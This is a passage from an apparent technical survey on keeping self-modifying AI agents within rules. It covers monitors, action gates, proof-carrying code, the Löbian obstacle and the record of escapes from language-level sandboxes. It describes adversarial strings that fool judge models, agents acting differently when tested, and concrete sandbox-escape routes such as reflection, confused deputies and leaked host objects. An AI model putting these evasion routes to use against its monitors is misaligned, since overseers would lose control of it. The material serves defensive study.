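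In the running example for Tether, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, so a check of each command's text alone would have to allow both or refuse both. Tether marks the inventory as sensitive, passes the mark on to the report when the agent copies the data, and refuses the second upload.

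Tether can hold back file changes only until the command ends, and it has to allow or block a network request before it is sent. Across commands, it therefore works like Schneider's monitor, with a record of where sensitive data has gone. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) says that the run-time monitors it covers provide only one-step or short-horizon guarantees. Monitors in general don't have this limit, since even the two-state monitor that forbids sending after reading works over runs of any length.

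### Gates in front of irreversible actions

Tool-using agents often take actions that nobody can undo, such as sending email or transferring money. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that must check each such action before it happens. The gate has a record of which earlier actions took effect, and it can allow the proposed action, block it or substitute another. It must prevent every policy violation without altering any series of actions that complies.

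Under Ray's main theorem, a gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise the histories from which the agent could still comply. The gate then allows an action if the resulting history is one of these and blocks it otherwise. To enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, the gate needs one running total per recipient and day. The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to any factual questions the policy raises, and that at least one series of actions complies with the policy.

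A gate can't enforce a rule such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." When the agent proposes a payment, a confirmation may follow, in which case the whole series of actions complies and the gate has to allow the payment. But if the gate allows it and no confirmation ever comes, the agent has broken the rule and the money is gone. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but only if the payment can wait. Replacing the payment with a different action doesn't help, because that would alter a series that might comply.

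Ray's formal definition of enforcement doesn't quite support this example. It counts a gate as sound if every finite history can still be continued so that it satisfies the policy. Under the payment rule this is always possible, so a gate that allowed everything would count as sound. The argument works under the usual definition, which requires the complete series of actions to satisfy the policy. The main theorem's proof also needs the usual definition.

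Ray also asks whether people can analyse the policies themselves, for example to find out whether a policy could ever block anything. If the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether a counter is zero, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every such policy. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computation, so one can write a policy that blocks an action exactly when a given program halts. A gate could still enforce this policy one action at a time.

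The question becomes decidable if counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and the rules treat each recipient separately. Once a counter has passed the largest number in any test, its exact value no longer matters, so there are only finitely many cases to check. The analysis also needs to examine only one recipient, because if the rules can block anything, they can do so in a history with a single recipient. It may take a long time but needs only polynomial memory. Spending caps, quotas and "send nothing after the user revokes access" all meet these restrictions.

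### When a fallible judge supplies the facts

Some policies depend on facts that no simple test can establish. Enforcing "never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" requires deciding what counts as personal information. A language model used for this will make mistakes, so the guarantee becomes statistical. A stricter threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless actions, and no gate that uses only the same information can avoid this trade-off.

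Ray sets the threshold using a sample of known violations. Suppose an agent takes H steps and the acceptable chance of any violation is δ. Calibrating the judge to miss at most a fraction δ/H of violations keeps the overall risk below δ on average, provided that violations in use resemble those in the sample. If an attacker can manipulate what the judge reads and raise its miss rate by up to η at each step, the bound becomes:

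chance of a violation ≤ δ + Hη

Over 20 steps, an increase of one percentage point per step adds up to 20 points to the bound.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. With a target miss rate of 5%, calibration made every judge block everything, mainly because the sample contained too few violations to justify a looser threshold. With a target of 10%, the judge based on Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. In another test, adding a fixed string of 16 tokens to the text the judges read raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges, even though the underlying violations were the same.

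Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without a gate that used a small language model as its judge. The gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. We therefore can't use records of an agent running without a gate to establish how safe it will be with one.

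### Classifying R1 to R4

The table shows which mechanisms can enforce each example rule exactly, for arbitrary programs in a general-purpose language.

| Rule | Check before the run | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: the edit changes only files in the agent's own folder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R2: the new version never writes outside its workspace | No | Yes | Yes |
| R3: the new version behaves as it would if the held-out tests did not exist | No | No | Only if it controls every route to the tests |
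| R4: the new version eventually finishes every task | No | No | No |

**R1** is decidable from the list of files an edit changes. A monitor can check that list while the harness applies the edit, and a rewriter can replace a forbidden edit with one that changes nothing.

**R2** has the same form as the boot-sector policy, with forbidden folders in place of forbidden cells, so a monitor or a rewriter can enforce it exactly. The monitor only has to check the path of each write, so it doesn't need a judge or a record of earlier writes. If the same monitor stays in place, R2 holds for every later version of the agent, whatever code the agent writes.

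**R3** is almost the same as the secret-file policy, and for the same reason no monitor can enforce it exactly. But a monitor could enforce the stricter rule that the agent never opens the test files. A rewriter could hide the test files from every operation that lists or reads files. Evaluators could get the same effect by keeping the files on another machine.

None of these measures works if the agent can learn about the tests in another way. The tests may have been in the language model's training data, or an earlier version of the agent may have left notes about them in memory. Changing the file operations doesn't remove either source. R3 can therefore be enforced only to the extent that someone can find and close every route by which the tests could influence the agent.

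**R4** is not a safety property, so neither a stopping monitor nor Ray's gate can enforce it. Edit automata can't either, because termination is not a renewal property. Rewriting also fails if equivalent programs must give the same outputs. Suppose a rewriter R made every program finish on every input, while preserving the outputs of programs that already did. Number all programs, and let D be the program that, on input n, runs the rewritten version of program n on n and adds one to the result. D always finishes, so R preserves its outputs. If D is program number k, then:

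D(k) = R(D)(k) + 1 = D(k) + 1

This is impossible, so no such rewriter exists. (If all programs that always finish counted as equivalent, a rewriter could replace every program with one that stops immediately. This would satisfy R4 but leave a useless agent.)

R4 has enforceable substitutes, such as Ark's limit on rounds or a deadline after which a monitor blocks every action. The monitor can't ensure that the agent hands in a finished result by the deadline, for the same reason that Basin and colleagues' monitor couldn't guarantee a delivery.

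### What the models assume

The favourable result for R2 depends on several assumptions that Schneider set out. The monitor needs enough memory for its rule and enough control to stop the program. Most importantly, it must observe every relevant event, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor.

A monitor can't enforce a rule about events it doesn't observe, however much computing power it has. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. There may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the monitor's definition of sending must include all of them. A denylist must be complete in the same way. A monitor at the operating-system boundary is better placed to enforce R2 than a check on source code, because ordinary file writes have to pass through the operating system however the program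 expresses them.

Covering every route takes work even there. Sistla and colleagues note that a program can copy data with standard utilities, chains of commands or direct transfers inside the operating system. If Tether failed to track one of these, it could treat a sensitive file as public. They therefore test it on randomly generated sequences of file operations whose correct labels they know. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether cautiously assumes that data passed between them.

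Tether was tested on two sets of recorded agent runs, one with 199 adversarial and 218 benign runs and the other with 145 adversarial and 1,372 benign runs. Among the runs within its scope, Tether blocked every adversarial one and wrongly blocked 2.3% of benign runs in the first set and 5.0% in the second. The scope excludes runs that relied on background services or databases that Tether doesn't trace, although Tether can block such interactions altogether. The scope also excludes attacks that violate no rule about files, data flows or privileges.

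The assumption that the program can't alter the monitor is especially hard to satisfy for a self-modifying agent. Sistla and colleagues assume that an attacker knows the policy but can't bypass or change the monitor. Their trusted base includes the operating-system kernel, the tracing layer, the temporary file system, the network proxy, the component that interprets the trace, and the compiler and runtime of Lean, the language they used to write the policy engine.

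R2 partly protects its own enforcement. A monitor that refuses every write outside the workspace also refuses writes to its own code, settings and saved state, if those are stored outside the workspace. But R2 restricts only what the agent writes, so the operating system has to separately prevent the agent from shutting the monitor down or getting a more privileged program to change it.

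## Requiring a proof before each self-edit

A host can enforce R2 (the new version never writes outside its workspace) without monitoring writes by requiring each new version to come with a proof that it keeps the rule. Tegmark and Omohundro propose this for advanced AI. Necula and Lee designed the technique, called proof-carrying code, to let an operating-system kernel run programs from untrusted sources (*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, 1996). *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) sets out the logic behind it in more detail.

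### How proof-carrying code works

The host first publishes a safety policy that lists the permitted operations and the condition that must hold before each. Suppose again that `save` is the only operation that writes to disk. A policy for R2 then needs one condition, that the path must be inside the workspace before any `save`.

Next, a mechanical procedure turns the program into a formula called the verification condition. It works backwards from the end of the program. At each `save` it adds the policy's condition, at each assignment it substitutes the new value for the variable, and at each branch it adds the branch's test as an assumption. Take this program:

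```python
path = workspace + "/" + today
save(report, path)
if len(tasks) < 0:
    save(report, "/shared/report")
```

Its verification condition is:

inside(workspace + "/" + today) ∧ (len(tasks) < 0 ⇒ inside("/shared/report"))

The part before the ∧ is true if `today` contains only digits and hyphens. The rest is true because a list never has negative length. The simple conservative check described earlier rejected both of these harmless pieces of code. A check that accepts proofs can allow them and still be sound.

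The program's author proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code. The host recalculates the formula from the code it received, checks the proof against that formula, and then runs the code as often as it likes with no further tests. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered code still satisfies the policy. The host therefore doesn't have to trust the author, but it does have to trust the policy, the procedure that calculates the formula, and the proof checker. The checker's core takes only a couple of pages of code in a simple implementation. Necula's hand-written network filters ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters in a standard system that interpreted them and tested each memory access.

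Checking a proof is mechanical, because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Finding a proof is much harder, and Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can find one for every program that keeps R2. That task falls to the program's author, and the host rejects even a good program if the author fails to find a proof. Loops are the main difficulty, because the author has to supply an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass. Necula doubted that proving programs correct this way would scale to realistic sizes, and hoped that compilers would generate the proofs instead.

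Adding run-time tests to the program can also make a proof easier. For an agent whose file paths come from a language model, this is probably the only practical way to prove R2. If the harness tests every path before saving, the proof only has to show that no write bypasses the test.

### Proofs about programs that change

The host can require a new proof at every edit, or someone can prove in advance that all code a program generates will have a given property. Proving this in advance requires a logic that does not assume the program's text is fixed.

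Cai, Shao and Vaynberg developed such a logic in *Certified self-modifying code* (2007). As Myreen describes it in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010), the logic treats a program as a set of code blocks that may overlap in memory and need not all be present at once. When execution reaches an address, one of the blocks for that address must be there. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg used the proof assistant Coq to verify many small programs for MIPS and 16-bit x86 processors, including some that generate code as they run. Their theorems guarantee a correct result only if the program finishes. Their processor model also leaves out the instruction cache, which may hold an outdated copy of code that the program has since overwritten.

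Myreen's model includes the cache, and the theorems also guarantee that the program finishes. They are about a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while running and then executes the result. The source language has eight instructions, such as "push a number" and "jump". One version of the compiler translates only the parts of a program that execution reaches, and overwrites calls to the code generator in its earlier output with direct jumps.

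To handle this, Myreen stated the invariant that memory always contains correct machine code for the parts translated so far and an intact code generator. Each step of execution preserves the invariant. The final theorem is that if the source program would run to its stop instruction, and there is enough memory, the machine code also finishes and gives the same result. The work took about 4,500 new lines of proof scripts and automation, on top of about 8,200 existing lines. It depends on assumptions about the hardware. Intel's manual is ambiguous about which jumps clear outdated code from the cache, so Myreen assumed that only one type does.

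These results show that properties of self-modifying code can be proved, but a self-modifying agent is a much harder case. Myreen's compiler can write only fixed translations of eight instructions, while an agent may write any code. The theorem also guarantees only that the machine code matches the source program, which might itself break R2. More general tools are still at an early stage. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) supports machine-checked proofs about arbitrary properties of real self-modifying machine code, but demonstrates them only on a toy program and a sketch of a hot patcher, a tool that updates software while it runs.

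### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its initial program contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. A set of axioms describes the hardware, the initial program, the environment so far as anyone knows it, the cost of computation, and the utility function that the machine should maximise. The searcher generates possible rewrites together with proofs until it proves a "target theorem" about one of them:

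u(make this rewrite now) > u(keep the current program and go on searching)

Here u is expected utility. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. Continuing to search could lead to any later rewrite, so the theorem implies that making this one now is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent. The conclusion holds in practice only if the axioms are also true of the actual machine and its surroundings.

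Some target theorems should be easy to prove, for example that doubling the speed of a frequently used subroutine is worthwhile if it takes negligible resources. But the machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful with its axioms, time and memory.

A Gödel machine might not stay within fixed limits. It proves that rewrites are useful, so it would respect R2 only if the utility function penalised violations heavily enough. A rewrite could also remove the proof requirement, if the machine proved that useful. With proof-carrying code, by contrast, the host keeps the checker and the policy out of the program's reach.

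### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that must prove its successors safe faces a logical problem that *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in a formal theory T that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the agent also needs to know that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

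Write □φ for "T proves φ". The agent needs □φ → φ for each claim φ that an action is safe. Löb's theorem, which applies to any theory with enough arithmetic, severely restricts when T can prove this:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T already proves φ. The agent would have to prove in advance that each of the successor's possible actions is safe, which would defeat the purpose of building a successor that can handle situations the agent hasn't analysed.

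Adding □φ → φ to T as an axiom for every φ makes T inconsistent, so it proves everything, including that a disastrous rewrite is safe. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, illustrate the danger with an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will still get pressed later. Waiting therefore seems fine, but every later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. An agent that uses standard set theory can't complete this argument, so it presses the button. The obstacle thus blocks this bad argument as well as good ones, and any solution must still block it.

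Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In the first, an agent starts with a strong theory and gives each successor a slightly weaker one whose soundness the stronger theory can prove. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites this way. The second uses an infinite sequence of theories in which each can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only theorems of the form "at every time t, a condition that an algorithm can check holds up to t". This allows unlimited rewrites. R2 has this form, since an algorithm can check whether a program has written outside its workspace by step t. R4 (the new version eventually finishes every task) doesn't, because it requires that for every task there is some time at which the agent finishes.

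Other proposals change what it means for an agent to trust a proof. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reasons about which statements an agent may assert rather than which are true, and suggests that a self-modifying machine may need limits on which parts of its code it can rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic of belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows, but the resulting agents don't always know what they know. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers estimators that revise their conclusions as new arguments arrive, and finds it plausible that they could trust themselves.

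Löb's theorem also doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use this to sketch proofs that certain agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. One proof assumes that utility depends only on outward behaviour and that the agent chooses its whole policy at once. They find this unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later decision that it couldn't predict. This result concerns what an agent prefers, so it wouldn't help a host decide whether to accept a particular edit.

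For R2, people can avoid the obstacle by keeping the proof checker outside the agent. Each version then needs a proof about its own writes, but no version has to prove that the checker's logic is sound. The people who install the checker assume this, as mathematicians assume their own axioms. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues similarly that an agent must already trust its own logic to act on any proof, so it can extend that trust to proofs from other agents. An agent that approves successors on this basis would still need some protection against the button argument, which relies on the same kind of trust.

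### Proofs written by language models

Proofs used to take too much effort for routine self-edits. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that this is changing, because proof checkers are becoming practical at scale and language models can propose a modification together with its proof. The model does not need to be reliable, because a small checker rejects its mistakes.

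Amin built a demonstration in a language whose programs can change their own interpreter. Each change to the rule for calling functions must come with a proof that existing programs keep their results, and the Lean proof checker verifies that proof. One accepted change multiplies a number in the function position by its arguments, so `(2 3 4)` evaluates to 24 while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numeric result, because no valid proof exists. A program can also change the policy that its edits must satisfy, but only if another check one level up approves the change.

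This is close to what a proof-gated agent would need, but the example is tiny and the policy would have to be different. Preserving the results of existing programs does not enforce R2, because it doesn't restrict what a program can do if it had no valid result before. An agent that could weaken the policy at every level would have no fixed limit, so at least one gate has to stay out of its reach.

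Reducing the work needed for proofs doesn't make it easier to write the right specification. In the `save` example, the condition "inside the workspace" might refer only to the text of the path. If a folder in the workspace is a link to a folder elsewhere, a program with a valid proof could still write outside. Someone has to notice this and include links in the specification. A program proved to satisfy R2 could also still use any of the covert channels that Lampson described, because R2 covers only writes to files.

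### Accepting edits on statistical evidence

Where a proof is out of reach, as for R3 (the new version behaves as it would if the held-out tests did not exist), a gate could accept a new version that performs well enough on a sample of tasks. *Darwin Godel Machine* calls the original Gödel machine's proof requirement impractical and replaces it with testing. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistics, since they rest on assumed probabilities. That is a fair criticism of the Gödel machine's utility proofs, but it applies little to a proof that a harness tests every path before writing.

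In theory, a statistical gate can limit the total risk over an unlimited number of edits by becoming stricter each time. Suppose a bad version is one that breaks some rule on at least 1% of tasks, and the gate accepts a candidate only if it passes m independent tests without a violation. A bad candidate gets through with probability at most 0.99^m. To keep the chance of ever accepting a bad version below 5%, the gate can allow a 2.5% risk for the first candidate and halve the allowance for each one after that:

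2.5% + 1.25% + 0.625% + … = 5%

The first candidate then needs 368 tests and the twentieth needs 1,678. The count must include rejected candidates because each one could have passed by luck.

Even if it works as intended, this gate provides much less than a proof. A version that breaks the rule on 0.5% of tasks doesn't count as bad, but it will probably break the rule within a few hundred tasks. If the rule protects the gate, one violation may be enough to disable the gate. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble later ones, that each candidate gets fresh tests, and that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. A violation of R3 may consist of behaving differently on tests, and the gate can't detect that from good test results alone.

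## The record of language-level sandboxes in general-purpose languages

Few programs come with a proof that they obey a rule such as R2 (the new version never writes outside its workspace). People running untrusted code in ordinary languages have often relied instead on a language-level sandbox, which restricts the code from within the language, without help from the operating system or hardware. Browsers used such sandboxes to run programs from web pages, databases to run users' functions, and search engines to run users' scripts. Several maintainers later abandoned their sandboxes and published their reasons.

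### Python's rexec and Bastion

Python once had two standard modules for running untrusted code. rexec created a restricted environment for the code, and Bastion gave it limited access to particular objects. The Python documentation's *Restricted Execution* page compared the environment to a padded cell and said that untrusted code "cannot break out of its cell". Grail, a web browser written in Python, used rexec to run applets, small programs that a browser downloads with a page.

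According to the Python documentation's *rexec* page, the module combined a denylist with several allowlists. The denylist contained the three built-in functions that open files, reload modules and import modules, which rexec replaced with restricted versions. The page explains that a denylist was preferred here because most built-in functions are harmless, and says it would be extended whenever Python gained a dangerous one. Allowlists covered the modules that code could import and the operating-system functions it could call. By default, code could read any file but could not write to any.

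The module controlled what names referred to when the program ran, and the interpreter also blocked some attributes through which code could have inspected its surroundings. None of this involved screening the program's text, and a syntactic check has less information available than these runtime controls did.

One example in the documentation comes close to R2. It permits writes only in `/tmp`, by testing that the path starts with `/tmp/` and contains no step up to a parent folder. The test rejects some valid paths. The authors defend this because they prefer simple code that is sometimes too strict to complex code that may contain an unnoticed security flaw. The example is still not sound for R2, because it doesn't check for links to other folders.

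Python 2.2 then unified built-in types with the classes that programmers define. In December 2002 a developer pointed out that restricted code that received one of these new-style classes could modify it. Another developer thought that changes to Python as large as this unification would be rare. Python's creator, van Rossum (2002), replied in *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?* that "every change is a potential security hole."

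Three weeks later van Rossum disabled both modules, rexec and Bastion. He wrote in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* (2003) that the holes since Python 2.2 were "big enough to drive an airplane carrier through" and that the project lacked the resources to fix them. According to the Python 2.3 release notes, nobody had the interest or the time either. Python 3 removed rexec, and for real security the documentation recommends separate processes or very careful cleaning of the code and data.

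Other software had come to rely on rexec, including the database PostgreSQL, which used it to restrict functions that users wrote in Python. Reifschneider warned PostgreSQL's developers about this dependence in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*. PostgreSQL later reclassified Python as an untrusted language, in which only administrators can create functions.

### pysandbox

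Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, released another sandbox, pysandbox, in June 2010 and hoped to add it to CPython, the standard Python interpreter, once it was safe. It built on a sandbox by a developer called Tav, which Python's core developers had broken soon after Tav challenged them to try. Stinner's *Python jails* (2011) describes a mixed design, with an allowlist for built-in functions and a denylist for object attributes.

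Three years later Stinner declared the project "broken by design", and *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) describes the failures that led to this. Three months after the first release, someone found that untrusted code could alter the table of built-in functions, on which the sandbox's own protections depended. Stinner blocked the usual operations for changing the table, but someone then found another with the same effect. More holes appeared seven months later. In a security contest in 2013, participants found two vulnerabilities in less than a day. One exposed the contents of files through error messages, and the other let untrusted code use introspection to reach the trusted part of the program.

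Each repair also removed part of the language, so the check rejected more and more harmless code, and it still wasn't sound. Untrusted code could no longer delete an entry from a Python dictionary, and programs could not pass arbitrary objects into the sandbox. Stinner concluded that nobody could use pysandbox for anything much more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`.

The file leak shows that blocking the functions meant for opening files is not enough, because functions with unrelated purposes can open files too. Stinner regarded the leak as proof that a sandbox inside CPython is impossible, but one leak can't prove that, and he closed this one by blocking the function responsible.

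His argument about the trusted base is better. Any flaw in the interpreter could let the untrusted code escape, and two of CPython's main source directories contained more than 126,000 lines of C. Removing names from the sandbox hardly reduces the amount of code that must be trusted. *Challenge* (D'Aprano, 2016) quotes a message in which Stinner pointed out that access to text strings alone exposes about 20,000 lines of C.

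Stinner recommended putting the whole Python process in an external sandbox, and pysandbox's own warning gives the same advice: "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!" His *Add a frozendict builtin type* describes a similar sandbox that PyPy, an alternative interpreter, already offered. The Python process has no privileges, and a second process receives and checks each of its requests to the operating system. In reply to Stinner's notice, Coghlan (2013), another core developer, wrote that he trusted only platform-level mechanisms, and that even Lua, a much smaller language, is hard to secure within a process.

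### Java's Security Manager

From its first release in 1996, Java had a sandbox, the Security Manager, which let applets run in a browser without access to the user's files or, for the most part, the network. Mullan (2021) explains in *JEP 411*, a proposal to Java's developers, that this was feasible because the first version had only eight core packages, so library authors could put a permission check before each sensitive operation. Java 1.2 extended the idea to all code. Every program would start out untrusted, and users would grant it specific permissions, which would limit the damage from accidental flaws as well as malice.

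This made the Security Manager a reference monitor, a trusted component that checks each security-relevant action and can block it. When a program calls the library to open a file, the Security Manager examines the chain of calls that led to the request and refuses it if any code in the chain lacks permission. Library code can mark a request as relying on the library's own permission, and the examination then stops at that code. For example, a program without permission to read files can still get the local time, because the library uses its own permission to read the time-zone file.

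Java's maintainers gave up the Security Manager mainly because hardly anyone used it and it took a lot of work to maintain. By 2021 Java no longer supported applets. For other programs, developers had to list every permission that the code and its libraries needed. This allowlist had no way to express exceptions, so developers couldn't grant everything except reading certain files. Many found listing permissions so laborious that they granted all of them. The checks also slowed programs down, so Java left them off by default.

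Mullan and Buckley report in *JEP 486* that more than 1,000 library methods had to check permissions and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges the way the time example does. Every change to any of these methods needed a security review. Java 24, released in March 2025, permanently disabled the Security Manager, and Oracle confirms in *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* that a later release will also remove the interface.

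The maintainers offer no replacement inside Java. They recommend containers, virtual machines and operating-system features, the same tools that confine programs in any other language. They tried to design a smaller mechanism that would intercept only chosen library calls, but found the requirements too varied. They didn't regard interception as a defence against attackers, since malicious code has "innumerable ways" around it.

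### How attackers escaped the Java sandbox

Disuse doesn't show that a sandbox is insecure, but working exploits can. The best quantitative evidence comes from Holzinger, Triller and colleagues (2016), in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*. They collected 87 public exploits, mostly for Oracle's version of Java and the rest for IBM's and Apple's. They tested each in isolation, discarded those that didn't work, cut the others down to the essential lines and merged duplicates, which left 61. Of these, 56 escaped the sandbox completely, three disclosed information and two made the system unavailable.

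Three analysts then broke every exploit into steps and recorded whether each step relied on a vulnerability or on an intended feature. They derived nine weaknesses from these steps. An exploit can use several weaknesses, so the counts overlap.

| Weakness | What it gives the attacker | Exploits (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted classes | Use of internal library code that is off limits | 32 |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | Access to code the program should not be able to load | 31 |
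| Definition of privileged classes | All permissions for the attacker's own code | 31 |
| Reflective access | Private parts of other code | 28 |
| Confused deputies | Calls made by trusted code on the attacker's behalf | 22 |
| Caller-sensitive methods | Checks skipped when the immediate caller is trusted | 22 |
| Method handles | Private parts of other code, through a newer alternative to reflection | 21 |
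| Serialization and type confusion | Objects in forbidden states, or treated as the wrong type | 9 |
| Privileged code execution | Attacker's code run with a trusted component's permissions | 7 |

A confused deputy is a trusted component that untrusted code induces to misuse its privileges. Confused deputies were especially useful to attackers in combination with caller-sensitive methods, which behave differently depending on which code called them. Such a method may skip its permission check because a trusted library called it, even though the library was only relaying an attacker's request. Each part can look harmless by itself, since the method works as designed and many of the deputies would not count as vulnerable if caller-sensitive methods did not exist.

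Holzinger and colleagues sort the exploits into three categories:

- 31 exploits (51%) gain access to a restricted class and use its powers. In 22 of them, a confused deputy and a caller-sensitive method do part of the work, so redesigning a few such methods would have stopped more than a third of the whole sample.
- 28 exploits (46%) need only a single vulnerability. The vulnerabilities are of many types and in many components, so no one redesign would remove them.
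- Two exploits (3%) break the rules that keep parts of trusted code private, and use this to switch the security checks off.

The last category was possible because Java stored the reference to its Security Manager in a private variable of the running program. Java therefore met Schneider's requirement that a program must not be able to alter its monitor only if every mechanism that keeps variables private worked.

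Patches often closed the reported hole without fixing the underlying problem, so attackers could replace the broken step of an exploit with a similar one. With minor changes, one exploit from 2013 still worked against a much later version of Java. The number of restricted packages grew from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a 2016 release of Java 8, and each addition gave the maintainers more to protect.

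The sample is clearly biased, since one security company supplied 52 of the 87 exploits and most of the working ones target Java 6 and 7. A collection of exploits also can't show how many attempts the sandbox stopped. The counts are therefore good evidence of how escapes work, but not of how often an attacker would find one.

### Two sandboxes for JavaScript

AngularJS, a Google framework for building web pages, let developers put small expressions in page templates and evaluated them in the user's browser. Up to version 1.5, it checked these expressions against a denylist. Its error messages from that time show that it refused references to certain objects, fields and function calls.

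AngularJS's developers did not intend its sandbox as a security boundary, and they told users so in the version 1.5 edition of the *Guide*. Users relied on it as one anyway, so the developers removed it in version 1.6, which the project's changelog dates to 8 December 2016. The maintainers explain on AngularJS's *Security* page that anyone who controlled a template could always run arbitrary JavaScript, so the sandbox had only reduced the problem.

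They add that even a perfect sandbox would not have made hostile templates safe, because a template can do harm with the data and functions that the page legitimately gives it. Their sandbox therefore enforced the wrong rule, and did so badly. They advise developers to keep users' input out of templates instead of relying on a sandbox.

The more ambitious vm2 library was built to run untrusted code on servers that use Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. The untrusted code shares a process with the host program but has its own global objects. vm2 is designed to wrap every object that passes between the two sides, and its security depends on wrapping all of them. Researchers repeatedly found ways, such as through error handling, to get an unwrapped host object to the untrusted code, which gave that code the host's full powers.

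In July 2023, after several critical escapes in a few months, vm2's maintainer discontinued it and told users not to run it in production. He recommended isolated-vm, which runs the code in a separate instance of the JavaScript engine with its own memory, so the sandboxed code and its host don't share ordinary objects. Work on vm2 later resumed, and in January 2026 the maintainer fixed another critical escape in the handling of asynchronous operations.

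### Which failures would defeat any denylist

Four causes account for most of these escapes, and some of them would recur however carefully someone wrote the list.

Reflection is hard to forbid with a denylist in Python because the language doesn't keep it in one place. Ordinary functions, classes and error reports all have attributes that lead to other parts of the program, and Stinner had to block them one at a time. In Java, 28 of the 61 exploits used reflective access. Any denylist that keeps such a language reasonably usable will probably leave some of these routes open.

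The trusted library is a problem even without reflection, because these languages give it ambient authority, meaning power that any code in a program can use without being given it. A library function can open a file no matter what code calls it, unless the function contains a check. An untrusted program can therefore cause a forbidden act by calling a permitted function, without naming the act or the resource in its own text. Pysandbox leaked files this way. Capability-secure versions of JavaScript address the cause by giving code only the objects it is supposed to use.

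In Java, this problem depended on how libraries used their authority. Holzinger and colleagues found only four exploits that targeted library code which explicitly raised its privileges and then called the attacker's code. All four were on IBM's version of Java. More than 20 exploited implicit trust in the immediate caller. Explicit grants are easy to search for, and the researchers take these counts as a sign that they are also easier to control, though they want more evidence.

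A language change can make a complete denylist incomplete, as new-style classes did to rexec. Method handles, which Java added in 2011, appear in 21 of the 61 Java exploits. An allowlist keeps out new constructs but not new attributes of objects already on the list, so it also needs review with each new version of the language.

A bug in the runtime, such as one that makes the interpreter confuse the types of two objects or corrupt memory, can let a program break a limit even when the list is right about what every construct is supposed to do. Developers can fix such bugs individually without redesigning the sandbox. But the bugs would defeat an allowlist or a proof about the source code just as easily, because all of these methods trust the language implementation. Type confusion played a part in only four of the 61 exploits. Ordinary mistakes in the library were far more common, and many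 of the 28 single-vulnerability exploits relied on them.

The distinction affects what a repair achieves. Fixing a type-confusion bug removes that bug, but adding another name to pysandbox's denylist did not address why the list was incomplete. Even fixable bugs matter to a host that faces an attacker, because new ones keep appearing in large runtimes. Operating systems have bugs too, but an external sandbox still helps because an attacker who escapes the language sandbox then has a second boundary to cross.

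### The sandboxes that remain in use

The public record makes language-level sandboxes look worse than they are. Maintainers write notices when they abandon a sandbox and researchers publish when they break one, but a sandbox that works leads to neither. Most of the systems above controlled the program while it ran, which should have made them stronger than a plain syntactic check. But they also let untrusted code use a large library and exchange objects with the host, which gave it more to attack than a small, closed language would.

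The search engine Elasticsearch tried both approaches. Users can send scripts with their queries, for example to rank the results. In 2014 it adopted Groovy, a general-purpose language that runs on Java, as the default for these scripts. Before running a script, Elasticsearch checked its syntax tree against lists of permitted classes and forbidden methods. Of all the systems here, this is the closest to the safeguard proposed for self-modifying agents. Within months, researchers showed that a script could bypass the check by using reflection to get from permitted objects to operating-system commands. In February 2015 Elastic, the company that develops Elasticsearch, disabled Groovy scripts in requests by default.

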